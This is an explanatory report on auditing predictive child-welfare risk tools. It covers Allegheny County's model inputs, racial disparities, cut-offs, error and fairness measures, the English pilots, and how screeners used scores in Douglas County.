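Marissa Gerchick and co-authors published their audit of the tool in 2023. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* presents the main findings. The auditors had the county's data on referrals from 2010 to 2014, the V2.1 weights and three months of scores from early 2021, so they could refit the model without certain inputs and see what changed. They oppose much of what the tool is for, but they based their tests on the county's own data and its main measure of accuracy. They asked the county for comment twice and had received none when they published.

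The auditors' first concern is inputs that record whether someone has *ever* been in a public system. Anyone who has been held in the county jail is marked permanently, even if they were never convicted. By contrast, Pennsylvania erases an unfounded maltreatment report after one year and 120 days, and the tool can no longer use it. The table shows how many referrals involved at least one person with each marker. The auditors counted a household as Black if the data recorded anyone on the referral as Black.

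| Lifetime marker | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The benefit markers were in the first version but not in V2.1. When the auditors refitted the model without the lifetime markers, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means it ranked about two fewer pairs correctly in every 1,000.

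The county defends its use of history on grounds of accuracy, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that every factor in the model has significant predictive power. This claim is compatible with the audit, because an input can predict removals by itself and still add almost nothing to a model that already has similar information. For example, a jail marker overlaps with the number of months in jail over the past three years. If two models are about equally accurate, the county has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether an old arrest should count against a parent indefinitely.

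A small change in AUC can hide larger changes for affected families. When the auditors removed all the juvenile probation data, the AUC again fell only to 0.737, but the share of affected families labeled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. The audit doesn't establish whether children in those families were safe.

Facts from a birth certificate are as permanent as the jail, probation and benefits records that the auditors concentrate on. The second version's inputs include the father's age at the child's birth and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy, an entry she can't change by quitting. An examiner should therefore sort all the inputs into those that expire, those that a family can change, and those that stay with the child until adulthood.

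### Benefits, treatment and disability

The county found that in the first version of the tool, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. Critics who say the tool simply penalizes people for using public services therefore overstate the case. The effect depended on who received the service, what it was and how recently they had used it.

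V2.1 used three behavioral health inputs: whether the child had any treatment record, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how long ago a parent had last used these services. The auditors found that among people whose data were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a treatment record scored up to three points higher. Three points can move a child from 15 to 18, the score at which the county investigates by default. The comparison does not show how many families cross that cut-off because of the record.

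Some of the conditions people are treated for are disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The marker is also the same for a parent whose illness endangers a child and a parent whose treatment is working. When the auditors refitted the model without behavioral health data, its AUC was again very similar, so the county would have lost little measured accuracy by leaving these records out.

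People with private insurance mostly don't appear in these records. In the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, acknowledged that people involved with public systems would therefore have higher scores than groups such as "white middle class folks". The department's director, Erin Dalton, said the county was considering adding private insurance data. That would treat families more equally, but it would require collecting medical information about more of them. The county could also equalize treatment by dropping the public records, apparently with little loss in AUC.

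### How race enters a model that leaves it out

The county left race out of the tool because adding it did not make the score more accurate. It acknowledges that race remains a factor through correlated inputs, such as criminal history. In the first version, up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had scores from 15 to 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. Scores from 1 to 9 went to 10 percent of Black children and 18 percent of white children.

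Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the total *z* for a juvenile probation marker and another 0.5 for a jail marker, whatever the family's race. Using the audit's percentages, Black households would gain an average of 0.46 (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.65) and other households 0.245 (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.40). The difference of 0.215 corresponds to about 24 percent higher odds of removal for Black households. The weights are invented, but any positive weights would produce a gap in the same direction.

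Other inputs can also act as proxies for race. The second version includes bands for the poverty rate, evidently that of the family's neighborhood, as well as Medicaid-funded births and earlier referrals. In a segregated county, a family's neighborhood is a good predictor of its race. If adding race to such a model doesn't improve accuracy, the reason may be that the other inputs already contain most of the information race would add.

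Higher scores for Black children don't by themselves prove bias, because some of these inputs may reflect real danger. But leaving race out of the model doesn't guarantee fairness. If police arrest Black parents for conduct they ignore in white parents, an arrest is weaker evidence of danger when the parent is Black, yet a model without race must give arrests of Black and white parents the same weight.

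An examiner can test whether the inputs could stand in for race by measuring how well a second model predicts recorded race from them. The examiner can then remove groups of inputs and recalculate the gap in high-risk labels, as the auditors did with the lifetime markers.

### Families with few or no records

The tool gives no score if the county has only demographic details, such as age and address, for everyone on a referral. This was true of about 10 percent of incoming referrals in April 2017. While the first version was in use, staff investigated 23 percent of referrals without a score, compared with 31 percent of those with low scores. The allegations in unscored referrals may have been milder, or the family's lack of history may have reassured staff.

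One person with a record is enough for the tool to score every child on the referral. In the second version, the model uses zero when the data for an input are missing. For most inputs, zero is also the value for someone who never had the experience. Some inputs have a separate marker for missing data, but many do not. The jail inputs cover only the Allegheny County Jail, so a father held in another county's jail gets the same zero as a father who was never arrested.

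Suppose a family moves from Ohio and the mother soon visits a county clinic. The clinic record allows the tool to produce a score, but the family's earlier referrals in Ohio are presumably absent from the county's data. The score may be low because the county has so few records on the family. A family with ten years of local records and no sign of trouble could get the same score, and the screener couldn't distinguish the two families by score alone.

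Poor record matching can have a similar effect. The county's software looks for people with more than one identity number but doesn't find all of them, so a score can omit records filed under a second number. The county has added a way for workers to report surprising scores. Showing how many people on the referral had records, and how far back those records went, would also help.

### One score for the whole household

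As in the first version, the screener sees only a result based on the highest score on the referral. The auditors give the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but under the county's rules the screener sees a high-risk label for the household and none of the three scores.

This rule makes larger families more likely to get a high score even if their children are individually at no greater risk. If each child has a probability *p* of passing the cut-off, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* children passes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, that probability is 10 percent for a household with one child, 19 percent for two, 27 percent for three and 34 percent for four.

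The real increase is smaller because siblings' scores are not independent. Siblings usually share parents, an address and much of their history with the agency. If their scores were always identical, a household with four children would have the same 10 percent chance as a household with one.

Most families fall between these extremes. Suppose one family in ten has a history that gives each child a 55 percent chance of passing the cut-off, while children in other families have a 5 percent chance. The average chance for a single child is still 10 percent. The chance that at least one of four children passes is about 96 percent in the first kind of family and 19 percent in the second, or 26 percent overall.

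In the county's own figures, scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of the child records used to set the scale, but about 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk definition in 2019. A household with a score of 20 therefore isn't necessarily in the top 5 percent of households.

The auditors compared the racial pattern under different ways of presenting the same model's scores, and then after removing the lifetime markers.

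| Design | Black households | Other households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's own score | Similar to others at most scores | Similar to Black families at most scores | Differences mainly at 1 and 20 |
| Highest score in the household | More often above 10 | More often below 10 | Especially large at 20 |
| High-risk label for the household | 33% | 20% | 13 points |
| High-risk label, five or more people on the referral | 47.4% | 30% | 17.4 points |
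| The same large referrals, without lifetime markers | Not reported | Not reported | 15.6 points |

Carnegie Mellon researchers found a similar gap in the tool's first version. Between August 2016 and May 2018, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children had scores high enough for a "mandatory" investigation, according to the Associated Press.

Family size explains only part of the difference. Referrals that involve Black children tend to list more children, but the auditors found that Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size. Their definition of a Black household complicates comparisons between households of different sizes, because a longer list of people is more likely to include both someone recorded as Black and someone with a high score. Comparing households of the same size largely avoids this problem.

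There is a reasonable case for using the highest score. County staff already had to assess every child on a referral before the tool existed, and the county considers the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim somewhat arbitrary. One child in danger is also reason enough to visit a home. But these are reasons to consider every child, which the screener could do better with all the scores. The county could also rank households against other households, so that a 20 again marked the top 5 percent. Fewer families of every race would then receive the highest scores, but their order would stay the same, so a racial gap would probably remain.

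### Where the cut-offs fall

The county sets default decisions for the highest and lowest household scores. The cut-offs that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024 differ from those in the 2019 rules.

| Label | Rule in 2019 | Share of referrals in 2019 | Rule in April 2024 | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Highest score above 17, with a child aged 16 or younger | 24% | Highest score 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Investigate |
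| Low risk | Highest score below 11, with every child at least 12 | 4% | Highest score 1 to 12, with every child at least 7 | Close without investigation |
| No label | All other referrals | 72% | All other referrals | None; the screener sees the number |

An agency can change the low-risk rule without changing the model, so an examiner who reviews only the model's weights would miss the change. In 2019, a call about a hungry seven-year-old could not receive the low-risk label, whatever the score. Under the newer rule it can, if his siblings are at least seven and no child in the household scores above 12.

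The high-risk rule also doesn't require the child with the high score to be the child who meets the age condition. If a 17-year-old with a long history scores 19, a call about a four-year-old sibling who scores 3 gets the high-risk label. The county reports that many of the high-risk referrals its staff choose not to investigate involve older children and allegations that don't seem to staff like abuse or neglect. It suggests directing such teenagers to other services, since hospital data show that they face a higher risk of serious injury.

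For the first version, the county set the "mandatory" cut-off to include as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of death or near-fatal injury from abuse. This purpose is clear and open to public debate. But a lower cut-off always includes more of these children, so the purpose alone can't determine where to set it. The county also has to decide how many families it is willing to investigate unnecessarily to find one more child in serious danger.

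County officials stress that workers have the final say. A supervisor can close a high-risk referral after giving a written reason, and staff can investigate a low-risk one. The Carnegie Mellon analysis examined what the scores alone would have produced, which Dalton called a "hypothetical scenario". She is right that unequal labels don't translate directly into unequal investigations. Under the first version of the tool, staff investigated 61 percent of referrals in the "mandatory" category and 47 percent in the category below.

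But a default that changes any decisions will carry some of the labels' racial disparity into those decisions. Suppose a high-risk label raises the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points, the difference between those two categories. A 13-point racial gap in labels would then add about 2 points to the gap in investigations. The label's true effect may be smaller, since staff would have investigated many of these families anyway.

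In its broadest defense of the tool, the county compares it with what came before. Liu and colleagues call this baseline the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning how an agency would decide without a model. Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to the same records but had little guidance on how to use them and no assessment tool. According to an older version of the county's web page, they screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones.

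These figures use the model's own scores to define risk, so they partly measure how often people disagreed with a model they had never seen. The outcomes make the comparison more convincing. Of the lowest-risk cases that staff investigated, 1 percent led to removal within two years, compared with about half of the highest-risk ones. If removal is a fair guide to danger, many of the low-risk investigations were probably unnecessary.

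The county also cites a California comparison between Structured Decision Making, a manual tool, and a model closely based on Allegheny's. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the manual tool ranked highest. Substantiated allegations were also more common in the group the model ranked highest (33.0 percent against 12.8 percent), so the model's advantage extended beyond predicting removals.

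Such results may justify using a model, but not every choice within it. The same is true of the county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), which found that most racial differences narrowed but did not disappear after the county introduced the LASSO version and related policy changes. The county could keep the model and still drop the lifetime markers, show each child's score or move a cut-off. To judge any of these choices, an examiner needs to compare the current tool with a version that differs only in that choice.

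## Measuring errors and racial disparities

Once an agency has chosen a cut-off, an evaluator can count how often the tool is right and wrong above and below it. The same counts can make a tool look excellent or useless, depending on which total they are divided by.

In a hypothetical county of 50,000 children, 500 will suffer severe harm within two years. The county's risk tool flags 2,500 children, including 200 of those 500.

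| | Severely harmed | Not severely harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 47,200 | 47,500 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

An examiner needs four measures. Three of them come straight from this table.

| Measure | Other names | Formula | In this county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | Flagged and harmed ÷ all harmed | 200 / 500 = 40% |
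| False positive rate | 1 − specificity | Flagged and not harmed ÷ all not harmed | 2,300 / 49,500 = 4.6% |
| Share of flags that prove right | Precision, positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged and harmed ÷ all flagged | 200 / 2,500 = 8% |
| Calibration | Agreement of predicted and observed risk | Among children with predicted risk *r*, the share harmed should equal *r* | Needs each child's predicted risk |

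The developer can truthfully report a false positive rate below 5 percent, even though a critic would also be right that 92 percent of the flags are wrong. Both figures count the same 2,300 wrongly flagged children. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either figure, because the tool classifies 94.8 percent of children correctly, while a tool that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent correctly.

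Error labels can also mislead, because studies define "positive" differently. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that flags struggling students, "positive" means that the software predicts success. A false positive is therefore a student who needed help but got no flag. Most child-welfare reports would call this a false negative. An examiner should ask for the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, as well as the percentages.

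Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, tested a copy of Allegheny County's first removal model on investigated children. When set to flag the quarter of children it scored as riskiest, the model detected 54 percent of removals and had a false positive rate of 20 percent. The best alternative, which combined 1,000 decision trees, detected 61 percent with a false positive rate of 19 percent. About 13 percent of investigated children went into foster care within two years, so roughly 29 percent of the first model's flags would be correct, compared with 32 percent of the alternative's.

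### Checking the predicted probabilities

Calibration concerns the probability behind a flag. If a model gives 1,000 children a 20 percent risk of removal, about 200 of them should be removed. To compare groups, the examiner repeats the check within each one:

P(removal | predicted risk = *r*, group = *g*) = *r*

The examiner has to ask for the predicted probabilities to run this test, because a score from 1 to 20 is only a rank. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two children who both score 19 may differ more in absolute risk than two who score 6 and 10.

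Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In the invented county, a model that gave every child a 1 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not distinguish children at higher risk from those at lower risk.

Effective help can also make a sound model look badly calibrated. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that a clinical risk model may appear to overestimate risk because treatment prevented some of the outcomes it predicted. If a county offers effective home visits mainly in one neighborhood, the model will seem biased against families there. Analysts can correct for this by comparing predictions with the outcomes expected without help. They have to estimate those outcomes, as Coston and colleagues did for Allegheny's calls.

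### When 92 percent of flags are wrong

The hypothetical tool is informative, since harm is eight times as common among flagged children as among all children. But most of its flags are wrong because severe harm is rare.

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.40 / 0.0465, or 8.6. Before a flag, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 8.6 gives the odds after a flag, 0.087 to 1, or a probability of 8 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 99, so the tool would have to catch the same 200 children while wrongly flagging only 200 others instead of 2,300.

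*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this reasoning to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its likelihood ratio for violent offenses is 4.3. At that ratio, 47 percent of its flags are correct when 17.3 percent of defendants go on to a recorded violent offense, but only 8 percent are correct when 2 percent do. An agency that takes a tool used on hotline calls, where removal is fairly common, and applies it to all newborns should expect a similar fall in the share of correct flags.

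Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what follows the flag. If a nurse offers each family a voluntary visit, the 2,300 families flagged in error lose an hour at most, and some will get help they wanted. If the visits prevent harm to a quarter of the 200 endangered children, the county would make 50 visits for each child it protects. Many people would accept that. However, *Fairness Theatre* describes two harms that also apply here: a mistaken flag can stigmatize a person and use up a place that someone else needed. The visit also has to be voluntary. If the nurse is a mandated reporter, and a refusal counts against the parent, the family faces something closer to an investigation.

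An investigation is much harder to justify at this error rate. Officials would question 2,300 families, interview their children and add to the records that later scores use. To defend the policy, the county would have to argue that reaching one endangered child is worth between eleven and twelve unnecessary investigations. It might reasonably argue this if its staff, working without the tool, investigated just as many families and found only 100 of the 500 children. Some of the 2,300 families may also be living with neglect that falls short of severe harm. But no caseworker or judge should treat the flag as evidence against a parent, since it is probably wrong about any one family.

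Workers need to interpret the absence of a flag as carefully as a flag. Only 0.6 percent of unflagged children are harmed, but these 300 children make up three in five of all those harmed. If workers close calls because the tool didn't flag them, they will miss these children.

### The English pilots of 2020

The main problem in the largest published English test was that the models missed children whose cases later escalated. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models for four local authorities, using three to seven years of their data. Social workers and managers chose eight outcomes to predict, such as whether a child whose case had closed would return within a year and then need a formal protection plan. The centre designed the models to identify cases that would escalate after a decision point, and some models also used the text of social workers' reports.

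The researchers decided in advance that a model would count as successful if its average precision exceeded 0.65. Average precision is the share of flags that prove right, averaged over cut-offs as the detection rate rises from zero to 100 percent. Random guessing would score about the same as the outcome's frequency, which was between 2 and 7 percent for seven of the eight outcomes. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021), none of the 24 models passed. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers considered this easy to reach because it came mostly from recognizing the many children who were not at risk.

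Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that on average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the centre, thought staff turnover and changes in practice made text an unreliable basis for prediction. In a poll of 129 social workers, only 26 percent supported using such tools to find families for early help, the most popular use.

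The result is a little less damning than the headlines. If four flags in ten are right for outcomes this rare, the models had found real patterns. A lower cut-off would have caught more children but also produced more wrong flags. The threshold for success was also demanding, although the researchers called it a low benchmark. Allegheny's models would probably have failed it, since only about three in ten of their flags were right at a cut-off that detected little more than half of removals. The pilots are good evidence against those models, built from that data, but they don't show whether larger or better linked records would do more.

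Interest in England has since moved largely to other kinds of software. Researchers have tried predictive models on early-help cases in Leicestershire, but the tools in everyday use mostly write and summarize text. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 151 authorities. Of the 110 that replied, 79 percent used AI in children's services. Among those users, 95 percent had Microsoft Copilot and 53 percent had Magic Notes, a product made for social work. Only a third of the responding authorities had staff who used statistical analysis, such as regression, in their daily work, so many would struggle to check a vendor's error rates.

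The national government knows little more. In *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), a call for evidence that closed in May, the Department for Education said it had "limited information" on how authorities use these technologies in practice. Bath, a family barrister, responded in *Predictive AI in children's social care* (2026) by calling for stronger legal and evaluative safeguards before predictive tools spread.

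### Why fairness measures conflict

To look for racial disparities, an examiner calculates each measure separately for each racial group. A tool usually can't produce equal results across groups on every measure.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 10,000 investigated children. Courts remove 10 percent of the children in Group A and 5 percent in Group B. In both groups, the tool flags half of the children who are removed, and 40 percent of the children it flags are removed.

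| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Removals the tool detects (50%) | 500 | 250 |
| Flags, if 40% are right | 1,250 | 625 |
| Wrong flags | 750 | 375 |
| Children not removed | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 750 / 9,000 = 8.3% | 375 / 9,500 = 3.9% |

So among children who will not be removed, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B, even though the tool performs identically for both groups on the other two measures.

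The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Write *p* for the share of children removed and *d* for the detection rate. Among *N* children, the tool correctly flags *dpN*. If a share PPV of all flags is right, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* children who were not removed gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × *d*

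Group A's false positive rate is (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.60 / 0.40) × 0.50, or 8.3 percent. For Group B, the first term is 0.05 / 0.95, which gives a rate of 3.9 percent. If PPV and *d* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher removal rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless every flag is right or the tool detects nothing.

Forcing the false positive rates to match creates a different disparity, because a flag becomes much weaker evidence about a child in Group B than about one in Group A. If Group B's rate rose to 8.3 percent and the tool still detected half of that group's removals, only 24 percent of Group B's flags would be right, compared with 40 percent of Group A's.

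Alexandra Chouldechova, who later led the Allegheny study, published the equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain a dispute over COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The maker of COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data had reoffended.

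The equation sets a limit, but an agency's current tool may be far from it, so the limit doesn't justify failing to look for a fairer model. If 80 percent of flags were right in both groups, the false positive rates would be 1.4 and 0.7 percent, and the gap would shrink from 4.4 points to 0.7. Developers can also search among models of similar accuracy for one with smaller disparities. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) did this with a simple points-based score for reoffending. Among models within 1 percent of the best result on the training objective, the search found one whose largest gap in error rates between any two subgroups was 5 percent on test data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also finds that false positives can be reduced without missing more true cases. Both use criminal justice data, so a child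 welfare agency would have to run the search on its own records.

### Choosing a measure for the decision

Since the measures conflict, the agency has to say which matters most for the decision at hand.

| Decision | What to compare first between groups | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating flagged families | False positive rate | It is the chance that a family without the predicted outcome bears the burden |
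| Offering scarce voluntary help | Detection rate | Children who need the help should have the same chance of an offer |
| Showing workers a probability | Calibration | A 20 percent risk should mean the same for every child |
| Closing low-scoring calls | Share of unflagged children later harmed | A low score should be equally safe to rely on |

Technical reports use specific terms for equality between groups on these measures. "Equal opportunity" means that detection rates are equal, and "equalized odds" means that false positive rates are equal as well. "Predictive parity" means that flags are correct equally often for each group, and "demographic parity" means that the tool flags the same share of each group.

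Many researchers reject the false positive rate as a test of bias. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against this use, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson as saying that most researchers don't use it this way. One good reason is that the rate depends on how many other children the tool correctly scores as low-risk. Suppose neighbors and teachers make groundless reports about another 9,000 children in Group A, and the tool correctly gives all of them low scores. The number of wrong flags stays at 750, but the false positive rate halves to 4.2 percent. Over-reporting a group can therefore make the tool look fairer to that group.

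The rate still describes a real burden on families, so an examiner should report it. A better way to judge whether the agency holds both groups to the same standard of suspicion is to compare how common the predicted outcome is among children just above the cut-off in each group.

Overall figures can also hide errors in smaller groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool that predicts which patients will die. Its designers had set it to overpredict deaths for both sexes so that it would miss few. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9 percent of its warnings about men were correct, but only 39.3 percent of those about women were. Dividing results into such small groups soon leaves few cases in each. If a county removed only 40 children from some group and the tool detected 20 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate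 would run from about 35 to 65 percent, so a ten-point gap from another group might be due to chance.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these measures depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate. If outcomes are recorded unequally across racial groups, an audit can apply every formula correctly and still miss that a tool is unfair.

Suppose half of Group A's removals in the earlier example were unnecessary. In both Groups A and B, 5 percent of children were in danger, but the agency also removed 500 children in Group A who would have been safe at home. If the tool flags necessary and unnecessary removals alike, the audit's results differ from the true ones as follows.

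| | Group A, by recorded removals | Group A, by real danger | Group B, by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 500 of 1,250 (40%) | 250 of 1,250 (20%) | 250 of 625 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 1,000 / 9,500 = 10.5% | 3.9% |

The audit counts unnecessary removals as correct predictions, so flags appear equally reliable in both groups even though they are half as reliable in Group A. A calibration check also misses this difference, because the model predicts those removals correctly.

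Extra recording is easier to see in the inputs. In the COMPAS data, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* found an average of 3.54 recorded risk factors for Black defendants and 1.96 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.8. The false positive rate for violent offenses was 14.2 percent for Black defendants and 4.9 percent for white defendants, a ratio of 2.9. The comparison shows that a moderate gap in records can accompany a larger gap in errors, but it doesn't establish that surveillance caused the difference.

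To test the outcome itself, an examiner needs another outcome measure that the agency doesn't produce. Grimon and Mills built an index of suspected maltreatment from hospital records, which cover the whole child population and don't rely on anyone's memory. More than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment fell in the top 1 percent of their index. Hospital records are most useful for comparing flagged and unflagged children of the same race. In Allegheny, the high-risk label was more weakly associated with injury visits among Black children than among other children. The label may therefore have been worse at separating endangered from safe children among Black families, a weakness that removal data alone could hide.

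Injuries are a rough measure, however. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with fractures or head or neck injuries. Hospital staff had coded only 3.2 percent as related to maltreatment. This many ordinary accidents make it harder to see a difference between flagged and unflagged children, so a weak association between flags and injuries doesn't prove that a tool is useless. Injury records also miss many cases of maltreatment. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70 percent of the children studied had no recorded injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment.

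Comparing injury rates between races is more likely to mislead than comparing flagged and unflagged children within each race. In *Racial and ethnic differences in pediatric unintentional injuries requiring hospitalization*, Jeffries, Puls and Hall found more admissions among minority children in the United States, with an especially large difference for firearm injuries. They say children's surroundings are a likely cause and bias among medical staff may contribute. Injuries caused by neighborhood dangers could therefore look like evidence of danger at home.

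### Small score differences and scarce places

Even when an error rate is fair at one cut-off, we can infer little from it about what happens when an agency has far fewer places than families. *The Accuracy Trap* examines this using 37,201 case notes about 583 families whom the Children's Aid Society of Toronto served between 2022 and 2025. A language model classified each note by whether it recorded progress on the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not record progress. The average score was 0.443 for the 178 families served by inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for the 405 served by outer Toronto teams.

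The researchers then simulated giving places to the highest-scoring families, with fewer and fewer places to give.

| Families who get a place | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.03 |
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.16 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 20.1% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

A difference of 0.058 in the average score has little effect when nearly every family gets a place, but when only one in twenty does, inner Toronto families are almost three times as likely to get one.

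The explanation lies in the shape of the score distributions. The study models each family's true standing, *Z*, as a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and separates the group averages by a gap Δ. The observed score is *Y* = ρ*Z* + √(1 − ρ²)ε, where ε is random noise and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how faithfully the score ranks families. If *t* is the cut-off, the ratio of the two groups' chances is

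*D* = P(*Y*_A > *t*) / P(*Y*_B > *t*) ∝ exp(*t* × ρ × Δ), for high values of *t*

Far out in the tail of a bell curve, a small shift in the average causes a large relative change in how many people lie beyond a given point. With a gap of 0.5 and a fidelity ρ of 0.8, raising *t* by one standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about exp(0.4), or 1.5. A noisier score has a smaller ρ, so more of the places go to the lower-scoring group by chance. Adding noise to the Toronto scores reduced the disparity.

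The arithmetic is sound, but "trap" may be too strong a word. If inner Toronto families really need more help, the agency should want to give them most of the places. The groups are also city districts, so the results don't directly measure racial disparities. The figure of 2.8 depends on only about 29 families, 16 from inner Toronto and 13 from outer Toronto. Bell curves with the two groups' actual averages and spreads would give a ratio of about 2.1. The choice of a ratio also matters, because the difference in percentage points peaks at 11 when a quarter of families get places, then falls to 6 when places are scarcest. The researchers defend the ratio, arguing that it reflects how closed a service looks to the group losing out.

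They recommend that agencies calculate the ratio for several possible budgets before adopting a ranking, and consider giving families with similar scores equal chances in a lottery. In Toronto, drawing the 5 percent of places by lot from the top 15 percent of families would lower the ratio from 2.8 to 1.6. Some of the highest-scoring families would lose their places to lower-scoring ones. That loss may be modest with these scores, because the language model's labels agreed only moderately with a human reader's, and the exact order of the top families was not very reliable.

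## Observing how workers use the score

Error rates describe a tool's recommendations, but what happens to a family depends on what workers decide after seeing the score. Their decisions can suffer from automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to dismiss a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice would help.

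An examiner who wants to know whether either is happening can talk to workers, study computer records of their decisions, or record their meetings.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and observation | How workers explain their decisions and what they believe about the model | Influence that workers don't notice or won't admit, and details they have forgotten |
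| Logs and decision records | Who opened the score, when, and what the agency decided, across thousands of referrals | The reasons, and whether the worker had already decided |
| Recorded meetings | What people said when the score appeared | Unspoken influence, conversations elsewhere, and how the team behaves without a camera |

Logs are the easiest way to observe how workers use the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016, the county had no way to confirm whether a screener had looked at a family's records. But a log entry showing that someone opened a score doesn't establish that the score affected their decision.

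### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It analyzes transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, held during a randomized trial of a new tool. The county assigned some teams to see the score and others to work without it. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals, some discussed with a score and some without.

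The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral. They spent about three minutes on the family's history and then four and a half on the new report. They then had a first discussion, usually for less than three minutes. Teams with access to the tool opened the score only after reaching an initial view, and they were supposed to consider it before making a final decision.

The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, while those with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. In the transcripts, workers discussed the score but never the percentages.

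When the score matched the team's view, workers accepted it without question and moved on. One worker said that a match means "you're good".

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated workers, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the referral, and a middling score pointed to neither. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate opened the tool and found an 8, which didn't help. Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The tool therefore helped least in some of the cases where the teams were most uncertain.

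When a score contradicted the team's judgment, workers usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old events and to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so it could not account for a child's fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. In one case, workers thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

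Other objections rested on mistakes about the model. One worker thought a score was probably low because the parent's only previous record was a drunk-driving charge. The model didn't use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score. Workers had those records in front of them during the meeting and tended to assume the model used them too.

A good reason to depart from a score can also be hard to tell from an excuse. One team closed a neglect referral that had a score of 19. A worker argued that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap, and had eventually made it home from school. These facts may have made an investigation unnecessary, but the worker mentioned them after the team had decided, to explain why the score was too high.

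Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards investigation. A more typical response came from a worker who said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." In the first case, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider some lacerations whose cause was unclear. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said she didn't feel comfortable, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation.

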